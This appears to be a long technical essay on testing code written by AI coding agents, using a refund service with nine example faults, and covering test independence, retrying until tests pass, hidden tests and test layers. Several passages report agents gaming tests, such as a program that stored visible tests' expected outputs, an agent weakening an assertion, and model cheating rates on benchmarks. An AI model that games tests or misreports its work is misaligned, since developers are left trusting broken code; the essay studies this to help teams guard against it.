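
```python
def test_earlier_refunds_count_towards_limit():
    assert needs_approval(already_refunded=15000, request=15000) is True
```

This test has the same inputs as the agent's own test but the opposite expected value. Someone who knows the rule supplied that value, so the test can serve for validation as well as verification. It will also expose F8 if another agent introduces the fault later.

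This is a quicker version of the workshops in specification by example, and it has some of the same weaknesses. The person who answers has to know what should happen. The developer who shortened the rule may have misunderstood it herself, and her answer would then confirm the misreading. Sometimes nobody knows, because the shop never decided. The question is still useful then, because it's better for a manager to decide than for an agent to decide without telling anyone.

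The wording of the agent's question can also influence the answer. A busy manager may approve a finished test without working out the result if the agent only asks whether it looks right. The agent can instead describe the case and leave the expected result blank, so that she has to work it out herself, as in Beck's double checking.

All this takes attention, which is already scarce in teams that can't keep up with code review. Suppose an agent asks 12 questions about a task and each takes a minute to answer. Twelve minutes is little time to spend on a service that handles money. But a developer who gives agents ten such tasks a day would spend two hours answering questions, and she might start to answer carelessly. If the agent asks the questions one at a time while it works, it may also sit idle while she is in a meeting.

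The agent should therefore ask most of its questions together at the start, and only about differences where a wrong guess would do serious harm. It can find some answers in the surrounding code, and for minor matters it can make a reversible choice and mention it in its summary. It should ask about the approval limit because a wrong guess could cost the shop money for months, whereas poor wording in a confirmation email would do little harm.

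The method works only if at least one of the agent's versions differs from the others on the point that needs clarifying. If every version applies the limit to each request separately, the agent will find no disagreement and won't ask about earlier refunds. Similarly, for F7, if every version lets any logged-in customer request a refund on any order, the agent has no reason to ask who may request one, and a person will have to raise the question.

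## When the agent writes the tests or works until they pass

Suppose an author, human or AI, misreads the shop's approval rule 20% of the time. If the same author writes the function and its test from one reading of the rule, the two agree even when the reading is wrong, so a misreading passes 20% of the time. If a second author writes the test and independently makes the same misreading 20% of the time, it passes only when both authors make it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time.

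In another 32% of cases, only one of the two misreads the rule, so the test fails and someone has to find out which one was wrong. Half of these failures are false fails.

The 4% figure also depends on the two authors' mistakes being unrelated. If the request is misleading, the second author might repeat 60% of the first author's mistakes, and a misreading would then pass 12% of the time.

### Copying the answer from the program

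An author can also take the expected value from the code. Suppose a developer asks an agent to add tests to a finished refund service that contains F4, so it sends dollars where the payments service expects cents. The agent runs the service with mocks, sees what it sends for a $50 refund, and writes this:

```python
def test_refund_message():
    payments, table = Mock(), Mock()
    send_refund("A17", 5000, payments, table)
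    payments.post.assert_called_once_with({"order_id": "A17", "amount": 50})
```

This is the mistake Beck warned about. The test passes while the service is faulty and will fail as soon as someone repairs the service. Programmers sometimes write such tests on purpose because they help check that tidying up old code doesn't change what it does, but they give no evidence that the old behaviour was right.

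The agent can make this mistake without running anything. It can read the code, notice the division by 100 and work out the 50, much like the model that wrote tests from faulty code in Hamidi and colleagues' study.

One possible remedy is for the agent to write down what the code should do before it writes any tests. Tufano, McClure and colleagues (2026) tried this at Google in *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts*. For each function, their agent first wrote a contract in Meyer's sense, stating what must be true before and after the function runs. It based the contract on comments, documentation and calling code, as well as the function's own code. It then wrote tests for those conditions.

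The researchers compared this agent with one that went straight to writing tests, using the same model (Gemini 3 Flash) and 90 past bugs from Google's software. Both agents received the corrected file without its existing tests and knew nothing about the bug. A test suite counted as detecting the bug if it passed on the corrected code and failed on the faulty version.

With one attempt per bug, the contract-first agent detected 41.1% of the bugs and the ordinary agent detected 36.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With five attempts, at least one of the contract-first agent's test suites detected the bug in 63.2% of cases, compared with 53.4% for the ordinary agent, a statistically significant difference. The contract-first agent used 38% more tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. The extra tokens seem worthwhile, since three of its attempts used fewer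 tokens than five by the ordinary agent and still detected slightly more bugs (56.6% versus 53.4%).

When the contract included the condition that the bug violated, the tests caught the bug in 55% of runs, compared with 19% when it didn't. But in 110 runs the agent stated the right condition and wrote working tests that still missed the bug, most often because the inputs were too simple or because the agent ignored part of its own contract.

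The agents in the experiment worked from corrected code, which is a serious limit for anyone worried about copied answers. A coding agent usually tests code that may still contain the fault, and its contract could list "sends the refund amount in dollars" as a guarantee. Tufano and colleagues expect comments and calling code to help an agent avoid this, but their experiment couldn't show whether they do. A plain-language contract does at least give a developer something to correct, since she is more likely to question "in dollars" than the number 50 in a test. The method allows for this review, but the researchers left it out of the experiment.

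### Can an agent's tests tell right from wrong?

Another way to avoid copied answers is to write the tests from the problem description, before anyone has fixed the code. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPATCHTEST*, measured how well agents do this. They collected 82,579 patches that coding agents had written for 619 tasks from existing benchmarks (27,749 correct and 54,830 wrong). They then ran each agent's tests for a task on all of that task's patches.

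The table's last column gives the share of tasks where the tests reproduced the original problem, rejected every wrong patch and accepted every correct one.

| Model | Wrong patches rejected | Right patches accepted | No mistakes on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

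GPT-5.6-sol's tests were the best at rejecting wrong patches, but they accepted only half of the correct ones. An agent that worked until such tests passed would often have to change correct code.

Both errors can occur in the same suite. In one task, the web server Caddy failed to start when its `default_bind` setting listed several addresses. GPT-5.6-sol's tests did not check the order of the addresses, as the official tests do, so they accepted a wrong patch. They also required an unrequested error message when the setting was empty, so they rejected a correct one.

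The description of the Caddy problem doesn't mention either point. In this study, a patch is "right" if it passes the official tests, so some of the agents' errors are disagreements about things the request left open. Lu and colleagues used a language model and human reviewers to remove tasks with poor official tests, which should have reduced this problem without eliminating it. They also removed the tasks that agents found easy. The last column is a harsh measure too, because each task had about 133 patches and a single wrong verdict failed the whole task.

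Agents can learn to write better tests. Researchers trained one version of a small model only on repairing bugs, and another on both repairs and examples of test-writing, chosen for how well the tests separated correct patches from incorrect ones. The share of tasks without a mistake was 1.3% for the first version and 3.9% for the second. The second version also repaired more bugs, solving 71.8% of SWE-bench Verified compared with 67.5% for the first.

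### How independent are two models?

Even if different models write the code and the tests, their mistakes may coincide. Long before language models, engineers studied a similar problem in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote on every answer. The vote works best if the teams make unrelated mistakes.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students from two universities each write a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Across a million random inputs, the programs failed together much more often than unrelated mistakes would explain.

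*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification, using five agent systems that ran 23 models between them and wrote in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs requested, 48 passed a screening test of 200 inputs, and 27 of those never failed on a million further inputs. But at least two programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. In 158 pairs of programs from different agents, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

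Most of the shared failures came from checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much bigger than necessary. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, although a radius of 5 is enough. A tester who took the same shortcut would have calculated the same wrong expected value. Ron and colleagues traced some other failures to an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure an angle.

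Combining the programs still helped. When the researchers took a majority vote within every possible group of three, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131.

This was a single, old specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 programming-contest problems and 12 models. On ordinary inputs, an average of 65.9% of the program pairs for each problem failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, the average was 71.8%. Voting among three programs gave 43% of the improvement expected if their failures were independent, and only 27% when all three came from the same model. Changing the prompt style made almost no difference, so prompting the same model differently is probably a poor substitute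 for using a different author.

Part of this overlap occurs because some inputs are harder for everyone. A fault still passes the shop's tests whenever the code and the test share it, whatever the reason. But most of the 12 models were small or old, and the evidence on newer ones is mixed. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models' failures were less like those of other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite for multiple-choice questions, where accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer, as were models from the same developer. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so it's hard to predict whether better models will be more or less independent testers.

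These studies compared answers with each other and never paired one model's code with another's tests. A tester has to work out the right answer much as a second programmer would, so the overlap is probably similar. Using a model from a different developer to write the tests should help, but a team shouldn't count on anything like the 4%.

### Trying until something passes

Even a test written by a fully independent author loses some of its value when an agent keeps trying until its code passes. Let *c* be the chance that one attempt is correct and *f* the chance that an incorrect attempt passes the tests. Assume for now that correct code always passes and that attempts are independent.

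An attempt is right and passes with probability *c*. It is wrong and passes with probability (1 − *c*)*f*. The chance that accepted code is right is the first of these divided by their sum:

*c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*)*f*)

The table shows what this gives for an easier task and a hard one.

| Chance that wrong code passes (*f*) | Easier task (*c* = 0.3) | Hard task (*c* = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 59% | 6% |
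| 0.1 | 81% | 17% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 67% |

With the same tests and the same 10% error rate, four out of five accepted programs are right on the easier task, but only one in six is right on the hard one.

The formula doesn't include the number of attempts because every attempt has the same odds, but more attempts make it more likely that the developer receives accepted code. On the hard task with *f* = 0.1, a single attempt passes about 12% of the time, so an agent limited to one attempt usually has to report that it failed. If it can make 20 attempts, at least one passes 92% of the time. Retrying therefore replaces most of the reported failures with accepted programs, most of which are wrong.

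A developer rarely knows *c* or *f*, but the results from Lu and colleagues allow a rough estimate for tests written by an agent. GPT-5.6-sol's tests passed at most 11.4% of wrong patches. They also passed only 50.2% of right ones, so the formula must include the probability that right code passes, *a*, and becomes *ca* / (*ca* + (1 − *c*)*f*). With these rates, accepted code would be right about 65% of the time on the easier task and 8% on the hard one. These figures are only illustrations, because both pass rates are averages and vary a lot from task to task.

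An agent's attempts aren't independent either, since it normally edits its last version in response to the error messages. This can raise *c*. After F5, for example, the agent can find the missing setting in the log, so its next attempt is much more likely to be right. But the messages also reveal which cases the tests check, and an agent that fits its code to those cases raises *f*. A misreading such as F8 is worse, because if the agent misreads the rule the same way every time and the tests are based on the same misreading, every attempt passes with the fault in it.

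### Thirty large programs with hidden tests

*SpecBench*, the benchmark that exposed the C compiler's missing checks, was built to measure how well passing tests indicates correct code when an agent has worked to pass them. In its main experiment, Zhao and colleagues gave agents 30 tasks, ranging from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). For each task, the agent received a written specification and visible tests that each checked a single feature. It could run these tests and revise its code over many steps.

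The researchers then ran held-out tests that combined the same features. According to the agent's specification, people would use the features together, so a program that fully met the specification would pass both sets of tests. Their main measure was the gap between the two pass rates.

Over roughly 2,000 runs, Codex, Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenCode almost always scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but often much lower on the held-out ones. The 90th percentile of the gap between the two scores, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines. On tasks over 25,000 lines it was 100 points, from a program that passed every visible test and none of the held-out ones.

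However, code size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it is a weak guide to any single run. Some small programs are difficult because of how their features combine, and some large ones consist of parts that hardly affect one another.

One task was to build a database that answers SQL queries. A query can select columns, join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups, and the visible tests checked these operations one at a time. Agents often wrote separate code for each operation. One such program passed 100% of the visible tests but 35% of the held-out ones. It failed on queries that joined employees to departments and then grouped them by a column from the departments table, because the grouping code had no information about columns that the join had added. The program needed a shared record of the available columns, but no visible test required one.

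Letting the agents take more steps didn't reliably close the gap. In several settings the worst gaps grew, as one would expect if some later edits helped only with the visible tests. The pattern was clearer in an earlier version of the study, included in the same paper, in which agents tried to speed up code for graphics processors. The visible measure was the speed of one piece of code on its own, and the hidden measure was the speed of a whole training job. The share of tasks that improved on the visible measure was higher than the share that improved on the hidden one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100.

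Zhao and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by adding visible tests that combined features. On the SQL task, the average gap fell from 35 points to 9, but the task had only 11 held-out tests, so the drop amounts to about three of them. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. The researchers conclude that extra tests help when the agent is able to do the work but had no reason to, and that they can backfire when the work is too hard for it.

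That conclusion doesn't fit well with the paper's terminology, in which every gap is "reward hacking" and is described as gaming the tests. Combining features is harder than building them one at a time, so an honest but limited programmer would have a gap too, and the study has no human programmers for comparison. The paper acknowledges that deliberate exploits were rare and that the SQL failure wasn't one. In at least one clear case of cheating, a program stored the expected outputs of the visible tests, and the search kept it because it scored higher than an earlier, genuine attempt. But most of the gap seems to come from incomplete work. A developer who merges the code is equally misled in both cases, but the cause matters when she chooses a remedy, because a rule against cheating won't help an agent that can't design a database.

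### Models that cheat more and models that cheat less

How often current models actually cheat varies widely. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 25 scenarios in which an agent could get a high score without doing the task. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

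These rates depend on the tasks. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate at 11%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The next-lowest rate was 39%, and Grok's was 78%. Both benchmarks show large differences between models, but neither measures how often an agent would cheat on a particular team's work.

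Gray Swan argues that even a low cheating rate matters because agents get many opportunities to cheat each day, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. If an agent had 50 opportunities a day and a 0.8% chance of cheating on each, it would cheat at least once on about a third of days. At 4.1%, it would do so on almost nine days in ten.

### Three remedies and their costs

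Held-out tests address selection most directly, because an agent can't fit its code to tests it never sees. Suppose they reject 80% of the wrong code that passes the visible tests and never reject correct code. This lowers *f* from 0.1 to 0.02. The share of accepted code that is correct rises from 81% to 96% on the easier task, and from 17% to about 50% on the hard one.

Someone has to write the held-out tests and keep them out of the agent's reach, and using them for feedback easily weakens them as a check. If the developer shows the agent a held-out test that failed, the agent can repair the fault, but the test is no longer hidden. If she says only that something failed and asks for another attempt, the test stays hidden, but the agent has little information for finding the fault. Repeating this until the code passes also selects for code that passes the held-out tests. A team could keep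 two batches, using one for feedback and saving the other for a single final check. Hidden tests must also check only what the request specifies, unlike some of those in SWE-bench Verified.

Held-out tests aren't always the best way to catch cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents short programming problems that were easy to cheat on. Held-out tests added very little to detecting the cheating, while a language model judge was highly effective in clear cases. A short program that stores its answers is easy to spot by reading the code. In a large program like the SQL database, every part can look reasonable, so a test that combines the parts is likely to be more useful.

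The shop can also forbid the agent to edit the tests. This stops it from weakening an assertion to get a pass, as Claude Code did with the Zipkin mock, but it doesn't stop the agent from fitting its code to the tests. It also means that after a false fail, when a test is wrong or the shop has changed a rule, the agent can't finish until a person steps in, and agents edit test files in most of their submissions. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent add tests freely and to require approval only when it changes or deletes an existing one.

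It also makes sense to bar a test-writing agent from changing the code under test. Tufano and colleagues threw out every run in which the agent had done so, because a failure might then have come from the agent's edit instead of the original bug. A shop that lets a test-writing agent edit the refund service would have the same trouble interpreting its results.

The third remedy, a separate test author, reduces the dependence between the tests and the code. If the author is another model, the main drawbacks are extra tokens and more false fails, and the remedy helps less the more the two models make the same mistakes. The test author should work from the shop's full rule without seeing the code, so that it can't copy a wrong answer from the code.

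A person who knows the shop's rules guards better against misreadings but costs far more. A team that can't keep up with code review can't write all its tests by hand, but it can divide the work. For the refund service, that person could write a dozen tests on who may request a refund, how much the shop may pay back and when a supervisor has to approve it. The agent could write the rest, including the tests for malformed order numbers and payments that time out, where a mistake is less likely to cost the shop money.

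## Do the three layers catch different faults?

P3 is the premise that the three layers run the code under every condition that matters. Teams combine tests of different scope because they expect each layer to catch what the others miss.

The claim that the three layers catch different faults has a strong version and a weak one. The strong version is that a layer can't catch certain faults, however good its tests are, because the condition that causes the failure is missing. For example, a test that writes to a mock table can't trigger a real refusal from the cloud. The weak version is that each layer in practice catches faults that the others happen to miss. We can check the strong version by reasoning about one fault at a time, but checking the weak version requires data from real projects.

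Google's *Test Doubles*, a book chapter on mocks, comes close to the strong version of the claim when it says that unit tests with mocks often need to be paired with larger tests that run the real dependency.

### Nine faults against three layers

In the table, "caught" means a layer's most routine tests expose the fault. A routine unit test tries to break one of the shop's written rules. A routine contract test replays a refund request against the payments service. A routine smoke test requests one ordinary refund from the deployed system and checks for status 201.

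| Fault | Unit tests | Contract tests | Smoke tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Caught: a test of the rule requests $60 on a $50 order. | Cannot be caught: the contract sets no limit on refunds. | Caught only if a test requests more than the customer paid. |
| F2 | Caught only if a test requests exactly $200.00. | Cannot be caught: the contract doesn't cover approval. | Caught only if a test requests exactly $200.00. |
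| F3 | Caught only if the test's author knew the real field name. | Caught: the payments service rejects the replayed request. | Caught, unless a fallback hides the error. |
| F4 | Caught only if the author expected cents. | Caught only if a test refunds an amount such as $49.99 and the service doesn't round it. | Caught only if a test checks how much the customer received. |
| F5 | Cannot be caught: with a mock, the code never looks up the address. | Cannot be caught: the test supplies its own address. | Caught, but only in the environment where the test runs. |
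| F6 | Cannot be caught: a mock table has no cloud permissions. | Cannot be caught: the test doesn't run under the cloud role. | Caught, unless the service ignores the database's refusal. |
| F7 | Caught only if a second customer requests the refund. | Cannot be caught: the message doesn't identify the requester. | Caught only if a second customer requests the refund. |
| F8 | Caught only if a test includes an earlier refund and expects the right answer. | Cannot be caught: each message is valid on its own. | Caught only if a test requests two refunds and expects the second to wait. |
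| F9 | Caught only if a test sends two requests at once to a slow mock. | Cannot be caught: the replay sends one request at a time. | Caught only if two requests arrive together, and even then not every time. |

The contract column covers only the contract with the payments service. Adding a contract between the shop's website and the refund service would change some "cannot be caught" entries, such as the one for F7, to "caught only if".

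The strong version holds for nine entries, all in the unit and contract columns. It holds for none in the smoke column because the deployed system contains the code, the settings, the cloud role and a working payments service, so enough smoke tests could in principle expose all nine faults. The strong version is therefore a good reason to add smoke tests to unit tests, but not much of a reason to do the reverse. Unit tests are worth adding for practical reasons. They can try hundreds of inputs in the time a deployment takes, and their mocks can produce rare errors on demand.

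Routine tests catch only F1, F3, F5 and F6. The other five faults pass all three layers unless a tester thinks of the particular case that exposes each one. She can then usually write that case as a unit test, so another layer would add little. F9 is a partial exception, because a unit test with a mock table can't show whether the real database's lock works.

### Unit tests and integration tests compared

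There is some evidence against the weak version. In *An Analysis of the Differences between Unit and Integration Tests*, Trautsch (2019) planted 627,507 small faults in 17 open-source Java projects and ran 38,782 existing tests to see which faults each one detected. He sorted the tests into unit and integration tests in three ways, using two standard definitions and the developers' own labels. He then compared how many faults each kind detected per thousand lines of test code.

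He found no statistically significant difference, either overall or for faults in calculations, data, interfaces or program logic. Textbooks imply that integration tests should be better at finding interface faults. Trautsch, Herbold and Grabowski (2019) concluded in the journal version, *Are Unit and Integration Test Definitions Still Valid for Modern Java Projects?*, that the definitions need rethinking.

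The study may have been too small to confirm the textbook view. Under one standard definition, integration tests detected an average of 184 interface faults per thousand lines and unit tests detected 88. A simple significance test on those averages gives a p-value of about 0.005. That would be convincing for a single comparison, but Trautsch made 30, so he set his threshold at 0.0002.

Unit and integration tests may catch the same types of fault but different individual faults. By the developers' labels, only unit tests caught 36% of the detected faults, only integration tests caught 38%, and both caught 25%. These figures support this weaker claim, but not very strongly. Different tests run different code, so almost any way of dividing a test suite in two would leave faults that only one half detects. A better experiment would compare adding integration tests with adding the same number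 of unit tests.

Trautsch's results also don't apply to F5 or F6, because he planted faults only in the code. People wrote the projects and their tests, so the proportions could differ for code and tests written by an agent.

Comparisons like this depend heavily on who labels the tests. In *What Types of Automated Tests do Developers Write?* (2025), Ivanković, Rimanić and colleagues asked three Google developers, each with over ten years' experience, to sort 100 tests into categories such as "unit" and "integration". The exercise stopped before the 25th test because the developers hardly agreed on any. One thought an integration test had to check the communication between units, while another thought it only had to run several units.

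Some evidence also suggests that a narrow test can find a fault that a broader test misses, even when the broader test runs the faulty code. *Augmenting unit test suites from integration tests* (2026) describes a method that turns integration tests into unit tests and adds assertions about intermediate values. The new tests detected planted faults whose effects never reached the integration test's final result. In the refund service, a broad test that checks whether a $20 refund goes through might still pass if the code got the total of earlier refunds wrong by a cent, but a unit test of that total would fail.

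### Failures that reached production

In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied a random sample of 198 serious failures that users had reported in five systems for storing and processing data across many machines. People had written these systems and tested them thoroughly. Yuan and colleagues concluded that a unit test could reproduce 153 of the failures (77%), which seems to leave few for the other layers to catch.

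However, their definition of a unit test was broad. One example starts three processes that act as a miniature cluster, which is far more than a single function in isolation. It's also much easier to reproduce a known failure than to anticipate it. Most of the failures required at least two events, such as a machine dropping out and a client then writing data, and the order of events mattered in 88% of these cases. The sample probably contained few faults like F5 and F6, because it came from bug trackers and users more often report configuration mistakes in discussion forums. The failures that were hard to reproduce depended on a particular environment or, like F9, on timing.

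In 92% of the 48 failures that hit all or most users, the software correctly reported an error and then handled it badly. Simple tests of the error-handling code could have exposed the fault in 58% of the 48. In one case, jobs hung on a cluster of 4,000 machines because a programmer had written a "TODO" comment where the code should have cleaned up after a rare restart. The refund service needs tests of its error handling, such as one in which a mock table rejects the write.

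*How to Fight Production Incidents?* (2022), by Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, looks at a cloud service instead. According to Satarin's 2023 slides of the same title, the researchers analysed 152 serious incidents at Microsoft Teams. Code faults caused 27.0% of them. Configuration faults (12.5%) and deployment errors (13.2%) together caused almost as many, which is a good reason to test the deployed system.

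The remaining 47.3% came from other services, infrastructure, databases, networks and authentication. Many of these presumably broke after release, when the tests had passed. A test run before merging can check how the refund service behaves when the payments service is down, but it can't show that the payments service will go down next month. P3 is therefore false if "every condition that matters" includes later changes in other systems.

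The study gives less detail on why tests had missed the faults. The researchers classed the best opportunity for automation as "manual test" in 25.7% of the incidents and as "config test" in another 5.9%. These categories don't distinguish unit, contract and smoke tests. This study and the one by Yuan and colleagues include only faults that got past testing, so neither can show how many faults each layer had stopped.

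### Incidents involving AI-written code

Similar data on AI-written code is hard to find, and most of the 2026 figures come from vendors' surveys:

- Undo, which sells debugging tools, surveyed 300 engineering leaders at large US and UK companies. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, reports that 81% had had a production incident linked to AI coding tools in the past six months.
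- New Relic, which sells monitoring software, commissioned a survey of 200 US technology leaders. According to Express Computer's *New Relic report reveals AI-generated code grades higher in review*, 94% rated AI-written code above human code at review, but 82% had had a production failure tied to it within six months.
- CloudBees, which sells software-delivery tools, found that 81% of technology leaders had seen more production problems from AI-written code, although 92% felt confident shipping it, according to TechTarget's *Vibe slop in coding*.

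All three companies sell products for the problem they describe. The percentages count organisations, so a company with one incident in 10,000 changes counts the same as one with a hundred incidents. In the New Relic survey, 67% of leaders said that AI wrote or heavily revised more than half of their weekly code, so most incidents at those companies would probably involve some AI-written code even if it were no worse than human code. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* lists edge cases, concurrency and complex changes of state among the weak spots of AI-generated code. These resemble F2, F9 and F8, which routine tests miss.

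*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a more careful study, covers 37,623 pull requests by five agents and by people working in the same repositories, and follows each merged change for 90 days. On several measures of quality and maintenance, the agents differed more from one another than from the people. An average for AI-written code may therefore be a poor guide to the code a particular team's agent writes.

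The outages of November 2026 show two ways a fault can get past all three layers, though neither case is known to involve AI-written code. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises Microsoft's initial report on its outage. In July, Microsoft released a fix for the servers in front of Microsoft 365. The fix contained a fault that made the servers lock up under a certain kind of load, and the fault stayed in production for over three months. Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage. As with F9, a test that sends one request at a time would have passed at any layer.

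The other way is to skip the tests. AI tools now find security flaws so quickly that companies struggle to test all the patches. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for US Senator Mark Warner linked botched patches to outages at several banks and in an internal National Security Agency system. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully.

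### How misses combine

Suppose that unit tests miss 30% of faulty changes, contract tests miss 50% and smoke tests miss 60%. If the misses are independent, the share that passes all three layers is:

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.09

Out of 100 faulty changes, 30 get past the unit tests, 15 of those get past the contract tests, and 9 of those get past the smoke tests. But if the contract and smoke tests miss the same 30 changes as the unit tests, all 30 get through. If instead each of those 30 contains a fault like F3, F5 or F6, the contract and smoke tests might catch them all.

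Trautsch's totals allow a rough check of whether real unit and integration tests miss faults independently. Tests that developers labeled as unit tests missed 61% of the planted faults, and those labeled as integration tests missed 60%. If the misses were independent, both would miss 36.6% of the faults, and the actual share was 36.9%. These figures are surprisingly close, but the totals combine 17 very different projects, and some of the planted changes may have had no effect that any test could detect. Planted faults also can't reproduce a misunderstanding shared by everyone who writes the tests.

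Several of the nine faults can get past all three layers. F8 does if whoever wrote the tests shares the misreading behind it, and F4 can in the same way. F2, F7 and F9 get through whenever nobody thinks of the case that exposes them.

Suppose 20 of the 100 faulty changes contain faults of this kind and pass every layer, while misses on the other 80 are independent. To keep the same overall rates, the unit tests must miss 10 of the 80, the contract tests 30 and the smoke tests 40. About two of the 80 get past all three:

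80 × (10/80) × (30/80) × (40/80) ≈ 1.9

In total, about 22 faulty changes get through, compared with nine if all the misses were independent. A fourth layer that caught half of the remaining independent faults would only reduce that to about 21. The shop would gain much more from a tester who asks what happens when a stranger requests a refund or when two requests arrive at the same time.

### When to run each layer

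The usual order is to run unit tests on every edit, contract tests whenever an interface changes and smoke tests before merging. Suppose the unit tests take two seconds, the contract tests one minute and the smoke tests ten minutes, including deployment. If the agent stops at the first failure, and the miss rates are the independent ones above, the average time spent testing a faulty version is:

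- cheapest first: 2 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 600 = 110 seconds
- most expensive first: 600 + 0.6 × 60 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 2 ≈ 637 seconds

Both orders let the same 9% of faulty versions through, but the agent gets a result almost six times faster when it runs the quickest tests first. The order makes no difference for a correct version, because all three layers have to run.

Running all three layers on every edit would reveal a missing setting sooner, but the agent would get only about five rounds an hour. If all deployment waits until the end, the agent may build a whole feature before it learns that its cloud role can't write to the table. If a task needs a new table or service, it makes sense to deploy a bare version early and run one smoke test.

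The rule to run contract tests "whenever an interface changes" is hard to apply because an agent may not identify its edit as an interface change. F3, for example, is a single wrong word in the code that builds a request. The shop could have a script run the contract tests whenever an edit touches code that builds or reads messages, and again before every merge.

Google uses a similar arrangement for its functional integration tests, as Ziftci, Greene and colleagues (2026) describe in *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google*. The tests normally start when a developer sends a change for review, and a failure blocks the change until someone resolves it.

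A repair after a failed smoke test creates a new version, so the earlier passes no longer apply. If the agent fixes F6 by rearranging the code that records refunds, it could break the refund limit. The version the shop merges should have passed all three layers without any edits in between.

### What a failure tells the agent

A failed unit test usually gives the agent a function, its inputs and a wrong answer. Trautsch confirmed few of the textbook differences between unit and integration tests, but one was that unit tests locate faults more precisely. *Lightweight Lexical Test Prioritization for Immediate Feedback* (2020) helps explain why. In its experiments with faults planted in Flask, a Python web framework, most tests detected only a small share of the faults, but a group of broader tests each detected about a tenth. A failure in one of those broader tests has many more possible causes.

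A failed contract test shows which message the two services disagree about. It doesn't show which service is wrong, so the agent has to check the agreed contract before changing either.

A failed smoke test may show only that a path is broken somewhere. Ziftci and colleagues report that the failed integration tests they analysed had a median of 16 log files and 2,801 log lines. In a survey of 116 Google developers, respondents often needed more than an hour to diagnose such a failure, and sometimes more than a day.

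An AI system can read logs much faster. Google's tool, using the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash, posted its diagnosis in a median of 56 seconds. Three experts judged it successful on 64 of 71 failures, although they counted a diagnosis as successful even if it only pointed to a relevant log line. In all seven unsuccessful cases, crashed programs had not saved their logs. The refund service should therefore store its logs outside the preview environment, so they survive a crash or the deletion script.

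When a test fails, the results from the other layers help locate the fault. If the unit and contract tests pass but the smoke test fails, the agent should check settings, permissions and network rules before it rewrites any business logic.

When a test fails, the test itself may also be at fault. *Efficient Black-Box Fault Localization for System-Level Test Code Using Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study of five automotive control units in which mistakes in the tests or their specifications caused 27% to 53% of test failures. At Huawei, faulty or outdated tests caused 27% to 46% of the failures in two sets of system tests.
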